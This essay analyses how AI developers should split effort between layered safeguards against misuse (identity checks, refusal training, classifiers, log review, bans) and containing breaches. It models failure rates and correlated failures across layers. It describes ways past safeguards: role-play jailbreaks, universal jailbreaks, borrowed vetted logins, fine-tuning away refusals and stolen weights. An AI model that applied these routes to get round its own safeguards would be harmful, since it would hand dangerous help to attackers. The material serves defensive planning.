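# Dividing effort between preventing AI misuse and containing the breaches that get through

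## What are the layers, and what counts as a breach?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's rules. *Addressing Misuse*, a summary of Google DeepMind's approach, defines it in much the same way. The definition excludes accidents and harm that a system causes without being asked to. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, says the dangers that most concern developers include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and help with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

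No known safeguard stops every attempt at misuse, so developers use several in sequence. This approach is called defence in depth, and each measure is a safeguard layer. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the layers as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but the next slice may cover a hole in the one before it.

Some measures take effect only after an attacker has got what he wanted. Detecting him, closing his account and fixing the vulnerability he used all take people and money that could have gone into reducing that vulnerability beforehand. A developer therefore has to ask where the next unit of effort would most reduce expected harm, which is the sum of the damage from each possible outcome weighted by its probability.

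### One attempt, from sign-up to shutdown

Suppose a man with little training wants to break into a company's network and hopes an AI model will do the skilled part. He turns to a hosted model, one that runs on computers the developer controls and answers users over the internet.

Someone who wants to misuse a model first needs an account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer's safeguards, starting with identity checks like those banks use. These checks will do little to stop a new user with valid documents. In this design, they are meant to make it difficult and conspicuous for a banned user to return under another name.

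The account also determines which version of a model the man in the example can use, and he gets the public one. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, likewise planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity functions of its model GPT-6 Astra to a group of testers first.

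That version has been trained to refuse harmful requests. The hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues trains its model to follow a written constitution that forbids help with the dangerous project. This training changes how the model responds but doesn't remove what it knows, so, as the Frontier Model Forum explains, a model that refuses a blunt request may still comply once the user rewords it, splits it into steps or puts it in a different context. A developer can also make refusals depend on the user's account. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes how Astra can refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

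Classifiers are separate AI systems, usually smaller than the model, that check for dangerous content. One checks the request before the model receives it, and another checks the request and answer together. If a classifier on Fable 5 detects a request in one of the fields it covers, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. The classifiers are also designed to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests the safety margin, and the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wider margin makes the classifiers more likely to block a disguised request.

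Every layer so far is meant to prevent misuse. If the man gets past them all, he has his answer, and the developer cannot take it back.

The conversation, however, may still be in storage. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread across many requests, each of which may look harmless alone. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) points out that analysis after the fact can use larger and slower systems than the classifiers that work during the conversation, because nobody is waiting for the result. In October 2024, Anthropic added an outline of such a process to its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model that is cheap to run would skim the conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model.

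Whether later analysis counts as prevention or containment depends on how much help the man still needs. Anthropic, writing about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, expected a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If that is right, catching an early conversation lets the developer withhold all the later answers. Anthropic acknowledged in the same report that someone might instead extract a workable plan quickly and carry it out without the model, in which case the analysis would come too late to withhold anything. The analysis can still help prevent misuse by other people, because a developer can train its real-time classifiers on any trick it finds, as Anthropic planned to do with its monitoring.

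The next layer is the user's account. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then to a warning and a ban. In severe cases, a person reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. The initial identity check matters here because a ban does little to stop someone who can open a new account in five minutes.

Banning one user doesn't stop others from using the same trick, so the developer also repairs the safeguard. Clymer and colleagues imagine models that are updated with newly found tricks every 24 hours. Actual repairs were slower, according to Anthropic's 2025 report. Adjusting the classifiers often took one to ten days, and the work took weeks to months when an attack exposed a fundamental weakness. Developers can also learn of tricks from sources other than their own records. Anthropic paid outsiders to report tricks and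 hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for them.

Finally, the developer can withdraw the model. Clymer and colleagues would restrict access only in an extreme case, but Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users in June 2026 after a US government order.

Developers' own lists of defences do not always separate prevention from containment. Anthropic came close in May 2025, when it described three tasks: making the system harder to trick, detecting the tricks that work, and improving the defences over time. The Frontier Model Forum sorts by technique instead, and puts classifiers that block an answer under the same heading as human review and the study of old logs. A developer that budgets by the Forum's headings could double its spending on "detection and intervention" without showing whether the money went to stopping breaches or finding them.

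### Breaches, jailbreaks and what nobody sees

A harmless example makes the terms easier to tell apart. A hypothetical developer forbids its model to give out cake recipes and has built all the layers above to enforce the ban.

A breach is an attempt that gets past all the preventive layers and obtains the help they were meant to withhold. If the layers are meant to withhold lemon cake recipes, a user who gets a complete recipe has achieved a breach, however he got it. He may not even have had to trick the model, because he could have borrowed the login of a pastry chef to whom the developer had granted an exemption. In real cases, the pastry chef would be a vetted customer with looser safeguards, and Anthropic counts the abuse of such exemptions among the routes an attacker might take.

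A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks refers to "unusual ways of prompting". For example, someone might ask for a play scene in which a baker dictates the lemon-cake recipe to an apprentice. If the model writes the scene but the output classifier recognises the recipe and blocks it, the jailbreak has got past the refusal training without causing a breach.

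A universal jailbreak works on most of the forbidden requests in a whole domain. If the domain were baking, it would be a paragraph that the user pastes in front of any baking question, and it would work as readily for éclairs as for lemon cake. Published definitions vary in strictness. Clymer and colleagues require a procedure, either automatic or trivially easy to carry out, that turns any question into a prompt whose answer matches what unrestricted access would give. Anthropic requires that the user be able to interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. Its 2025 report requires less coverage, with detailed and accurate answers to the majority of questions in a domain, and treats universality as a matter of degree. Under all of these definitions, the danger is that one discovery can be reused for later questions, and whoever makes it can pass it to people who could never have found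 it themselves.

Many breaches are trivial. Suppose the cake classifier also blocks lemonade as a safety margin. A user who gets the model to provide lemonade has committed a breach, because the classifier was set to block it, but he has gained next to nothing. Anthropic, judging its own product, classed the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 as minor. Whether or not that judgement is right, some breaches matter much less than others, so the number of breaches is a poor measure of harm.

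Containment is everything done after a breach to limit the harm. The cake developer finds the baker's scene in its records, closes the account, retrains the classifier on plays about bakers and warns other developers about the trick.

In an unnoticed breach, the user copies the recipe and leaves without the developer noticing, so the developer can't begin any of the deliberate steps of containment. The Frontier Model Forum observes that the developer may still discover the breach later, because reviewing stored logs can reveal patterns that real-time systems missed. Under a rule like Fable 5's, the developer usually has 30 days to do this. Once it has deleted the conversation, it depends on someone outside to report the breach.

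### Why the layers need a host

Almost everything described so far happens on computers that the developer controls. A model's weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine its answers. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model on their own machines without an account. The developer's classifiers do not screen those requests, the developer receives no log of them, and the copy stays the same even if the developer repairs or withdraws the model.

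People can get a model's weights by downloading them, if the developer has published them, or by stealing them. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that open-weight models, whose weights are published, trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year. Google DeepMind (2025) gives theft as a reason for strong security, since raw access to the weights would let attackers bypass the guardrails, and Anthropic's 2025 report treats theft as a separate path to harm.

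Refusal training does travel with the weights, because it is part of them, but fine-tuning can undo it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to remove the refusals. Researchers have also tried to make models unlearn the dangerous knowledge itself, but according to Bengio and colleagues, fewer than 100 examples can reverse that too.

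Removing dangerous material from the training data is a more robust measure. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this protects open-weight models better than changes made after training. But a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt or by fine-tuning. Much of the material that would help an attacker also helps doctors and security engineers, so removing all of it would make the model much less useful to them.

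A developer that publishes its models' weights mostly loses the choice between prevention and containment once it releases them. One that hosts its models keeps that choice only while the weights stay secret, so the usefulness of all its other spending depends on keeping them secure.

### What there is to divide

In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving people from various teams. The company gave no headcount and did not say what those people had been doing before, so how much the move set back other work is unknown. Still, it shows that a developer can shift people on this scale within weeks when a release depends on it.

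Every check on a request also takes extra computing power. Anthropic described the burden of its 2025 classifiers as moderate. OpenAI reported a significant burden when it began to monitor all of Astra's external work with tools, but that system watches for misbehaviour by the model itself, so it gives only a rough indication of what equally broad monitoring for misuse would require. Smaller monitors use less computing power, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that they may be less accurate.

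Safeguards make users wait. A check adds a fraction of a second or more to an answer, but the larger delays come before release. Fable 5 launched with a biology classifier that blocked most biology questions, and Anthropic later explained that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

So the company released the model on time, with safeguards that wrongly refused some of its users' harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model. Anthropic said that at least one safeguard fired in under 5 percent of sessions, but that is an average over all users. For a biologist, it might be nearly every session.

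Analyzing conversations later spares users delays and refusals, but it gives them less privacy because the conversations must be stored. Some business customers will not let a developer store theirs. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises these customers a system that keeps the data in cloud infrastructure they control. Until that system is ready, eligible customers may use the model with no data retention, so their conversations can't be analyzed later.

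A developer can trade these resources against one another. Staff can spend time rewriting a classifier's rules so that it blocks fewer harmless requests. Anthropic says, for example, that its newest cybersecurity safeguards block 60 percent fewer harmless requests than before. A developer could also narrow the safety margin and put more computing power into analysis afterwards. Users would then get fewer refusals, but some dangerous answers would reach them before any analysis.

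## How does one compare effort spent on different layers?

A wider safety margin denies users some harmless answers, and a larger review team costs more in salaries. To choose between them, a developer needs a common measure of their benefits. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg worked out such a measure for the much larger problem of dividing money among ways to prevent human extinction.

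Their model has three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from occurring, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets humanity survive a global catastrophe and recover from it. The probability p that a given risk causes extinction is

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention, g the probability that it then gets past response, and e the probability that it then gets past resilience. Since g and e are conditional on the earlier failures, the formula holds even if the layers don't fail independently. If a risk that gets past prevention usually gets past response as well, g is large.

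Halving any of the three factors halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare proportional reductions and ask which factor a given budget could halve the most times. Comparing percentage points would mislead, because a ten-point cut halves the risk if the factor starts at 20 percent but reduces it by only a tenth if the factor starts at 100 percent.

For the same reason, they advise against spending on a factor that is stuck near 1. If a large asteroid causes a catastrophe, it will very probably be global, and it is unclear what a response could do. They would instead put the money into deflecting asteroids and securing food production for afterwards. But a factor can also be near 1 because nobody has yet tried to reduce it, and then the first improvements may be cheap, so one has to know why a layer stops so little before giving up on it.

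They recommend spreading the budget across layers when every layer has a decent chance of stopping the risk. The easiest improvements to one layer run out, and at some point halving the risk again takes less effort at another layer. A small budget may run out before that point, so the advice applies only to those with a relatively large total budget.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers how to divide a budget among layers against one risk, or one fixed group of risks, but not how to divide it among different risks. They also acknowledge that it leaves out cases where work on one layer helps or harms another. In a pandemic, for instance, traffic restrictions might slow research on a treatment.

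### From extinction to misuse

Misuse of a hosted model also has to get past one layer after another, so the formula can be adapted to it, although its inventors did not propose this use:

expected harm = attempts × product of the pass probabilities × harm per breach × (1 − d × r)

Each preventive layer has a pass probability, the chance that an attempt gets past it after getting past the earlier ones. Harm per breach is averaged over all breaches, including the many that cause no harm. The last factor represents containment, where d is the probability that the developer notices a breach and r is the share of the harm that the developer then averts.

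Researchers who study AI-enabled crime already use the rest of this structure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the yearly number of attacks by the probability of success and the harm per success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) also separates the number of attackers from the number of attempts each one makes. In both papers, success means that the attack on the victim works, not just that the attacker gets help from an AI model.

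Prevention and containment can be compared by how much each reduces expected harm. Suppose a model faces 10,000 misuse attempts a year. Ten percent get past its refusal training, and 5 percent of those get past its classifiers, which leaves 50 breaches. Without containment, the average breach would do $100,000 of damage. The developer notices half of the breaches and averts 40 percent of the harm from those, so the containment factor (the share of harm that remains) is 0.8 and the expected harm is $4 million a year.

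Halving either pass probability would save $2 million. To save as much through containment, the developer would have to raise d × r from 0.2 to 0.6, for example by noticing three quarters of the breaches and averting four fifths of the harm from them. Better repairs and faster bans can't do this alone unless the developer already notices at least three fifths of the breaches.

Counting in halvings lets a developer rank the layers on a route without knowing the number of attempts or the harm per breach, because both affect every layer on that route equally. Experts also find these two numbers the hardest to estimate. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change one kind of attack, the answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than for probabilities. Part of that difference is inevitable, because a probability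 can't exceed 1. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now.

Containment can do little once a model's weights are published (the containment factor stays close to 1), so the developer has to focus its effort before release. Identity checks may stop few newcomers who have valid documents (a pass probability near 1), so a developer worried mainly about newcomers would do better to put its effort into other measures.

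### Two ways to spend ten units

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open how fast each probability falls as spending rises, and suggest that further work assume specific curves. Whether a developer should spread or concentrate its effort depends on the shape of those curves. In the invented example below, a developer has 10 units of effort to divide between two layers, classifiers and account checks. With no effort spent on either layer, every attempt gets past both.

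Suppose first that returns are steady, so each additional unit of effort removes the same percentage of what still gets through. Putting x units into classifiers multiplies their pass probability by exp(−0.5x), and putting y units into account checks multiplies theirs by exp(−0.3y). Halving a layer's pass probability therefore always takes 1.4 units for classifiers and 2.3 for account checks, regardless of how many units that layer has already received. Classifiers are always the better use of the next unit, so all ten units should go to them.

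Now suppose that returns diminish, and the factors are (1 + x)^−1.5 for classifiers and (1 + y)^−1 for account checks. The first halving from classifiers takes 0.6 units of effort, the second 0.9, the third 1.5 and the fourth 2.3. The first three halvings from account checks take 1, 2 and 4 units. A developer that always chooses the halving that takes the least effort will start with classifiers and soon alternate between the two layers.

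The exact optimum is the split at which a little more effort on either layer would reduce that layer's pass probability by the same percentage. With ten units of effort, that means about 6.2 for classifiers and 3.8 for account checks. The next table gives the share of attempts that get past both layers.

| Units for classifiers / account checks | Steady returns | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
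| 10 / 0 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 6.2 / 3.8 | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 5 / 5 | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 0 / 10 | 5.0% | 9.1% |

The size of the budget also matters. Under diminishing returns, the first half unit should go entirely to classifiers, because until then additional effort achieves more there than on account checks that have received none. A developer with less than half a unit to spend should therefore not spread it across layers, a condition that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues attach to their advice.

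A developer that wrongly assumes diminishing returns and splits its effort evenly lets through almost three times the minimum number of attempts. If it wrongly assumes steady returns and puts everything into classifiers, it lets through about two and a half times the minimum. The worst mistake is to concentrate on the wrong layer, since putting all ten units into account checks lets through more than seven times the minimum whether returns are steady or diminishing. So a developer that doesn't know which layer responds better has a reason to spread its effort, even if returns are steady.

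Returns can also increase, so that each halving of a layer's failure rate takes less effort than the one before. This happens if every unit of effort removes a fixed number of percentage points, since going from 100 to 50 percent takes 50 points and going from 50 to 25 takes only 25. Concentrating effort on one layer then helps even more. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) gives an extreme case. If one defence never fails and another always does, nothing gets through, although their average failure rate is 50 percent. Two defences that each fail half the time would let a quarter of attacks through.

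No real defence has a failure rate of zero. *Defense in Depth* (2019), an earlier model of computer security, includes a minimum failure rate for even the best defence. As a layer approaches this minimum, each further halving of its failure rate takes more effort and eventually becomes impossible, so effort has to move to another layer, however much early effort reduced the failure rate.

Security economists often use curves like the steady one, but this is a modelling convention, not evidence about AI safeguards. *Morshed* (Abdallah, Khalil and colleagues, 2020) assumes such a curve in its model of attacks on computer networks. It also reports an experiment on how people divide a defence budget, in which 145 students distributed 24 units over the links of a small network for ten rounds, with a cash bonus for a successful defence. In one network, the best strategy was to spend nothing on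 a particular link, but only 29 percent of the students left it undefended.

The students were not security professionals, but Abdallah and colleagues cite a review in which 9 of 13 direct comparisons found no difference in behaviour between students and professionals. An evenly spread safeguards budget may therefore reflect a habit of giving every layer something. A developer that wants to justify such a budget should be able to point to signs of diminishing returns, or to real doubt about which layer works better.

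### When one layer changes the next

These examples assume that work on one layer leaves the other's pass probability unchanged. In practice, a stronger first layer changes who reaches the second.

In a hypothetical case, 90 novices and 10 experts attack a model. The first layer lets through 20 percent of the novices and all of the experts. The second lets through 10 percent of the remaining novices and 80 percent of the experts. On average, 28 people get past the first layer and 9.8 get past both.

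The developer then improves the first layer so that only 10 percent of the novices pass. The number of people who get through it falls by about a third, to 19, but the average number of breaches falls by only 9 percent, to 8.9. The second layer now seems weaker, with its pass probability up from 35 to 47 percent, because more than half of the people who reach it are now experts. A developer that measured each layer separately and multiplied the improvements would greatly overestimate its gain. Common-cause failure, in which several layers fail together for the same reason, has a similar effect.

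Anterola and colleagues make a related simplification in their model of cyberattacks. They give each stage a success probability that doesn't depend on the attacker's skill, and they ignore correlations between stages. Their formula is correct if someone has measured the conditional probabilities, but those measurements go out of date when a safeguard changes.

Interactions between layers can also help the developer. Analysing stored conversations limits the harm from the original breach, and the tricks it uncovers can be used to lower the classifiers' pass probability. Banning a user limits what he can do with his breach and prevents his later attempts, at least until he opens another account. A developer who counts only one of these effects for each measure will spend too little on it.

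### Why layers multiply and routes add

An attempt has to get past every layer on its route, so the chances of getting past each layer multiply. Someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack might trick the public version, borrow the login of a vetted customer or steal the weights. Each route has its own layers, and an attacker needs only one route, so total expected harm is the sum of the expected harm from each route.

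In their model, Anterola and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the stages an attack must complete and add up the expected harm from different kinds of attack. When an attacker has two ways to complete a stage, such as phishing or exploiting a software flaw to enter a network, they calculate the chance of completing it as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). If both probabilities are small, this is nearly their sum.

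The difference can cancel the benefit of a good safeguard. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to trick the public model and 1 percent succeed, while 50 people try borrowed logins and 90 percent succeed. These invented numbers give 10 breaches through the public model and 45 through borrowed logins. If the developer halves the success rate on the public model, that prevents 5 of the 55 breaches. But if the improvement leads six of the 1,000 people to borrow a login instead, the total ends up above 55.

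Halving the pass probability for borrowed logins would have prevented 22 or 23 breaches. In general, halving the pass probability on one route prevents half of the harm that comes through that route. To compare routes, a developer therefore needs estimates of how many people use each one and how much harm they do, even though these uncertain quantities cancel out when comparing layers on a single route.

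A neglected route also limits what all the other work can achieve. Anterola and colleagues estimated how much a developer would have to restrict a model roughly as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. To keep the additional harm below $1 billion a year, effective exposure would have to fall to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access, or about six halvings. The estimate rests on their own assumptions about attacks and access, and they call it illustrative. If stolen logins alone kept exposure at 2 percent, no improvement to the public model's classifiers could meet the target.

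Some measures protect several routes at once. *Modeling Arbitrary Layers of Continuous-Level Defenses in Facing with Strategic Attackers* models this by letting a defender assign resources to any group of targets that are close together or work in similar ways. For an AI developer, log analysis might cover both ordinary and borrowed accounts, but not stolen weights running on someone else's machines. Its benefit would then be the sum of the harm it prevents through each type of account.

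Attackers can also use other companies' models, which a developer cannot prevent. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's statement that its safety framework would reduce society's risk effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. If a comparable model with weaker safeguards is available, some of the attackers that a developer turns away will use it instead, so the developer's breach count will fall by more than the harm does.

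### Attackers who choose and learn

Attackers look for the weakest route, so dividing effort is partly a game between attacker and defender. Operations researchers have studied such games for physical and computer security. Bier, Nagaraj and Abhichandani (2005), in *Protection of simple series and parallel systems with components of different values*, found that the best allocation depends on how the components fit together, how cost-effective protection is, and what the attacker wants and can afford. In reliability engineering terms, separate routes are like a series system, which fails if any one component fails, while layers on a single route are like a parallel system, which fails only if all its components fail.

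*Modeling defensive resource allocation in multilayered systems under probabilistic and strategic risks* (2025) compares random and strategic threats, using data on school shootings as an illustration. If attacks occur at random, the defender should invest more in the outer layers than the inner ones. If a strategic attacker responds to the defences, the defender should divide resources so that no layer is a more attractive target than another. This second result assumes that the attacker can choose which layer to attack. A user of a hosted model has to get past its layers in order, so this result applies better to the user's choice of attack route.

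*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009) shows that a system's layout can favour either concentrating defences in one layer or spreading them across several. The defender tries to minimise the attacker's return, which is his gain relative to his spending. In a simplified data centre, the defender does best by putting the whole budget into one set of barriers that every route must cross and dividing it among all the openings in that set. In another example, the best defence puts half the budget at the outer edge and half deeper inside, which holds the attacker's return to 1. If the defender puts everything at the outer edge, the attacker targets the database and earns a return of 5.

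The preprint *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models how a defender should divide a budget between prevention and detection. Once attackers are capable enough, the defender should spend the whole budget on prevention. Below that threshold, the best division can include both. However, detection in this model can itself add to the most extreme losses, and the stronger that effect, the lower the threshold. Reading logs has no obvious similar effect for an AI developer, so the result is weak evidence against spending on monitoring.

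Attackers can also learn from failure, which changes how layers combine. If three layers each stop 95 percent of attempts and every attempt starts afresh, an attacker needs 8,000 attempts on average. Lohn considers an attacker who keeps each layer open after defeating it. By his formula, n(1 − p)/p for n layers with pass probability p, that attacker needs only about 57, because the attempts needed for each layer add instead of multiplying. A notice that tells users which classifier blocked them may help an attacker learn in this way.

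The defender's best response is to make those attempts risky. If each one has a 5 percent chance of being detected, an attacker who needs 57 of them has only about a 5 percent chance of going undetected. This detection happens before a breach, so it counts as prevention and is separate from d in the formula for expected harm.

Lohn works through a case with 100,000 attackers and 15 defences. Each defence takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5 percent chance of detection. The probability that at least one attacker gets through is just under 5 percent. Doubling any one of the number of defences, the attempts needed to break each defence or the detection rate lowers this probability to about one in 100 million. In this model, the developer should therefore improve whichever of the three takes the least effort to double.

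Few developers could count on 15 defences with separate weaknesses. Lohn also assumes that when defenders detect an attacker, they learn which defences the attacker has broken and can repair them all, whereas Anthropic's deeper repairs could take months. Finally, he assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, because they fear that defenders are listening. But people who misuse AI models do trade tricks on public forums and black markets, and someone who copies a universal jailbreak may need only one attempt.

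## When does it pay to concentrate on a few strong layers?

In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, Oscar Delaney (writing as OscarD, 2025) said he had only ever heard people speak well of defence in depth. This made him suspicious, so he looked for cases where one very secure layer would be better. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, whose model of extinction risk favours spreading a large budget across layers, all commented on his draft.

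He begins with the case for spreading effort across many layers, which rests, like theirs, partly on diminishing returns. A country's thousandth nuclear warhead, for example, adds much less deterrence than its tenth. Work on many layers can also use a wider range of resources and skills. Separate threats may need separate layers, since screening orders for synthetic DNA doesn't stop a virus that jumps from an animal. People are also bad at proving that real systems are safe. Even code that experts have checked thoroughly may contain a flaw they missed, so a second layer guards against misplaced confidence in the first. And a layer that stops few attackers may still delay them, raise their costs or expose them.

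He gives five arguments for concentrating on a few strong layers instead. Layers may fail together, a capable attacker may get past every layer below a certain strength, a small team may get increasing returns from working on a single layer, some layers may be far more cost-effective than others, and having more layers may hide mistakes. Each argument holds only under certain conditions.

### What a shared cause costs

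OscarD illustrates the first argument with a security system whose alarms, cameras and digital locks all depend on one power supply. A burglar who cuts the power defeats all of them. This is a common-cause failure, and even a moderate amount of it changes how much protection multiple layers provide.

Suppose that two layers each fail against 10 percent of attempts. If the failures are independent, both layers fail against 1 percent. Now suppose that a fifth of each layer's failures come from a cause that the layers share, so 2 percent of all attempts get past both. Each layer also fails against another 8 percent for reasons of its own, and these failures coincide in about 0.6 percent of attempts. In total, about 2.6 percent get through.

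A third layer of the same kind lowers this only to about 2.1 percent. Adding more layers can't lower it below 2 percent, because the shared cause makes them all fail together. The table gives the share of attempts that get through for other degrees of overlap, still assuming each layer alone fails 10 percent of the time.

| Failures with a shared cause | Two layers | Three layers | Floor for any number of layers |
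|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| One in twenty | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| One in five | 2.6% | 2.1% | 2% |
| Half | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The third layer stops 90 percent of attempts when tested alone. But when it sits behind the other two, and a fifth of failures come from a weakness all three share, it stops less than a quarter of the attempts that reach it, because most of those got past the first two layers through that weakness.

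Reducing the shared cause of failure may therefore stop more attempts than adding another layer. If the developer keeps two layers and halves the shared failures, about 1.6 percent of attempts get through, fewer than with a third layer. If it instead halves the failures specific to each layer, about 2.2 percent get through. The calculation leaves out how much effort each option takes, and a shared cause can be hard to remove. For example, replacing a model that several safeguards depend on takes more work than adding a filter.

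The case for a single good layer is also stronger when the failures of weaker layers overlap. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safety technique that fails 1 percent of the time with ten that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures coincide perfectly, they all fail together 10 percent of the time, ten times as often as the single strong technique fails. By the arithmetic used here, the ten weak techniques do worse than the strong one once more than a tenth of their failures share a cause.

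A weakness shared by every layer sets a minimum breach rate, which is more serious when there are many attackers. *Defense in Depth* finds that the number of defences required grows more slowly than the number of attackers. If layers are independent and each lets through a tenth of attempts, a developer facing ten times as many attempts needs only one more layer to keep breaches constant. But if 2 percent of attempts succeed through a shared weakness, ten times as many attempts mean at least ten times as many breaches from that weakness, however many layers the developer adds.

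A second layer can still be useful. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, criticise programme managers who assume that a redundant component halves the probability of failure, since that requires independent failures, which are rare. But they add that redundancy generally does lower the probability. *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures* proposes a boundary to help designers decide how much redundancy is worth having at a given rate of common-cause failure, taking into account the price of the extra components. In the table, when a fifth of failures are shared, a second layer is well worth having, but the value of a third is doubtful.

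### Why safeguards fail together

Software engineers have tried to avoid shared failures by having separate teams write the same program, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. If two versions each fail independently once in a thousand uses, they fail together once in a million. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) reports that in experiments the versions' failures were quite strongly correlated. Even so, systems that combined several versions were much more reliable on average than a single version.

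Separate teams are not enough, because the versions still receive the same inputs, and some inputs are hard for everyone. Littlewood and Strigini apply a formula for this to intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for attacks:

P(A and B both miss an attack) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here Q_A and Q_B are the two detectors' average miss rates, and θ_A and θ_B are their chances of missing a particular attack. The last term, the covariance, is positive if A and B tend to miss the same attacks, zero if there is no such pattern, and negative if each detector tends to catch the attacks that the other misses.

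The same formula applies to two classifiers on an AI model. In an invented example, 90 percent of harmful requests are blunt and 10 percent are disguised. A classifier misses 2 percent of the blunt requests and 82 percent of the disguised ones, or 10 percent overall. If the developer adds a second classifier with the same miss rates, 6.8 percent of harmful requests get past both, even if their failures are independent within each type of request. If the developer instead adds a layer that misses 32 percent of the blunt requests and 12 percent of the disguised ones, only 1.6 percent get past both, although that layer alone misses 30 percent overall, three times as many as the first classifier.

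The two layers with the best individual scores may not make the best pair. Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for choosing each layer to be strong against whatever is most likely to get past the others. Choosing layers this way requires test results for each type of attack, and they complain that published tests of intrusion detectors often gave only an average.

An average also depends on what attackers are trying at the time. If they all learn to disguise their requests, 67 percent of attempts in the example get past the matching classifiers, and about 10 percent get past the mixed pair.

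Littlewood and Strigini argue that whether redundancy helps against a deliberate attacker depends on the attack. Some security specialists doubt that it helps at all, because anyone who can defeat one defence can defeat two copies of it. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of the 13 root servers that help computers find addresses on the internet. An attacker who has to guess a separate, well-chosen password for each server needs 13 times the effort, while one who finds a back door in software that all of them run needs hardly more effort than for one server. The same specialists object that probabilities don't apply to acts that people plan, but a defender can use them to describe uncertainty about when the next successful attack will come and what form it will take.

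A harder problem for their approach is that nobody can know how likely a detector is to miss each possible attack. Littlewood and Strigini accept this and suggest estimating miss rates for broad types of attack instead. These estimates will be rough, but a developer that ignores overlap is also making an estimate by assuming that the covariance is zero.

There is some evidence that AI systems' errors overlap, though it comes from other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and in a larger set of 349 models, those with the same basic architecture did too. More accurate models also agreed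 more, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture, so buying a classifier from another company may not remove the overlap.

That measure concerns which mistake two models make when both are wrong. But a pair of safeguards fails whenever both miss the same request, even for different reasons. A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues is closer to a stack of layers. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked applicants independently, only 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interviews. With the language models, about 20 percent received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared error may not explain the whole gap.

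*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three different companies, on 568 forecasting questions. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. For human forecasters, the paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. Exam questions, job applications and forecasts are not attempts at misuse, and all of these results come from models that developers have since replaced. The results still make it a poor default to assume that safeguards fail independently, though they don't measure how much a particular developer's safeguards overlap.

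Several practices could make the overlap worse. A developer might build its classifiers from the same base model as the assistant they protect, so that wording that causes errors in one also causes errors in the other. It might train several layers on the same collection of harmful requests, and none of them would be trained to catch a danger missing from that collection. If one group designs every layer, its misunderstandings can affect them all, which is why software engineers tried to keep their teams apart.

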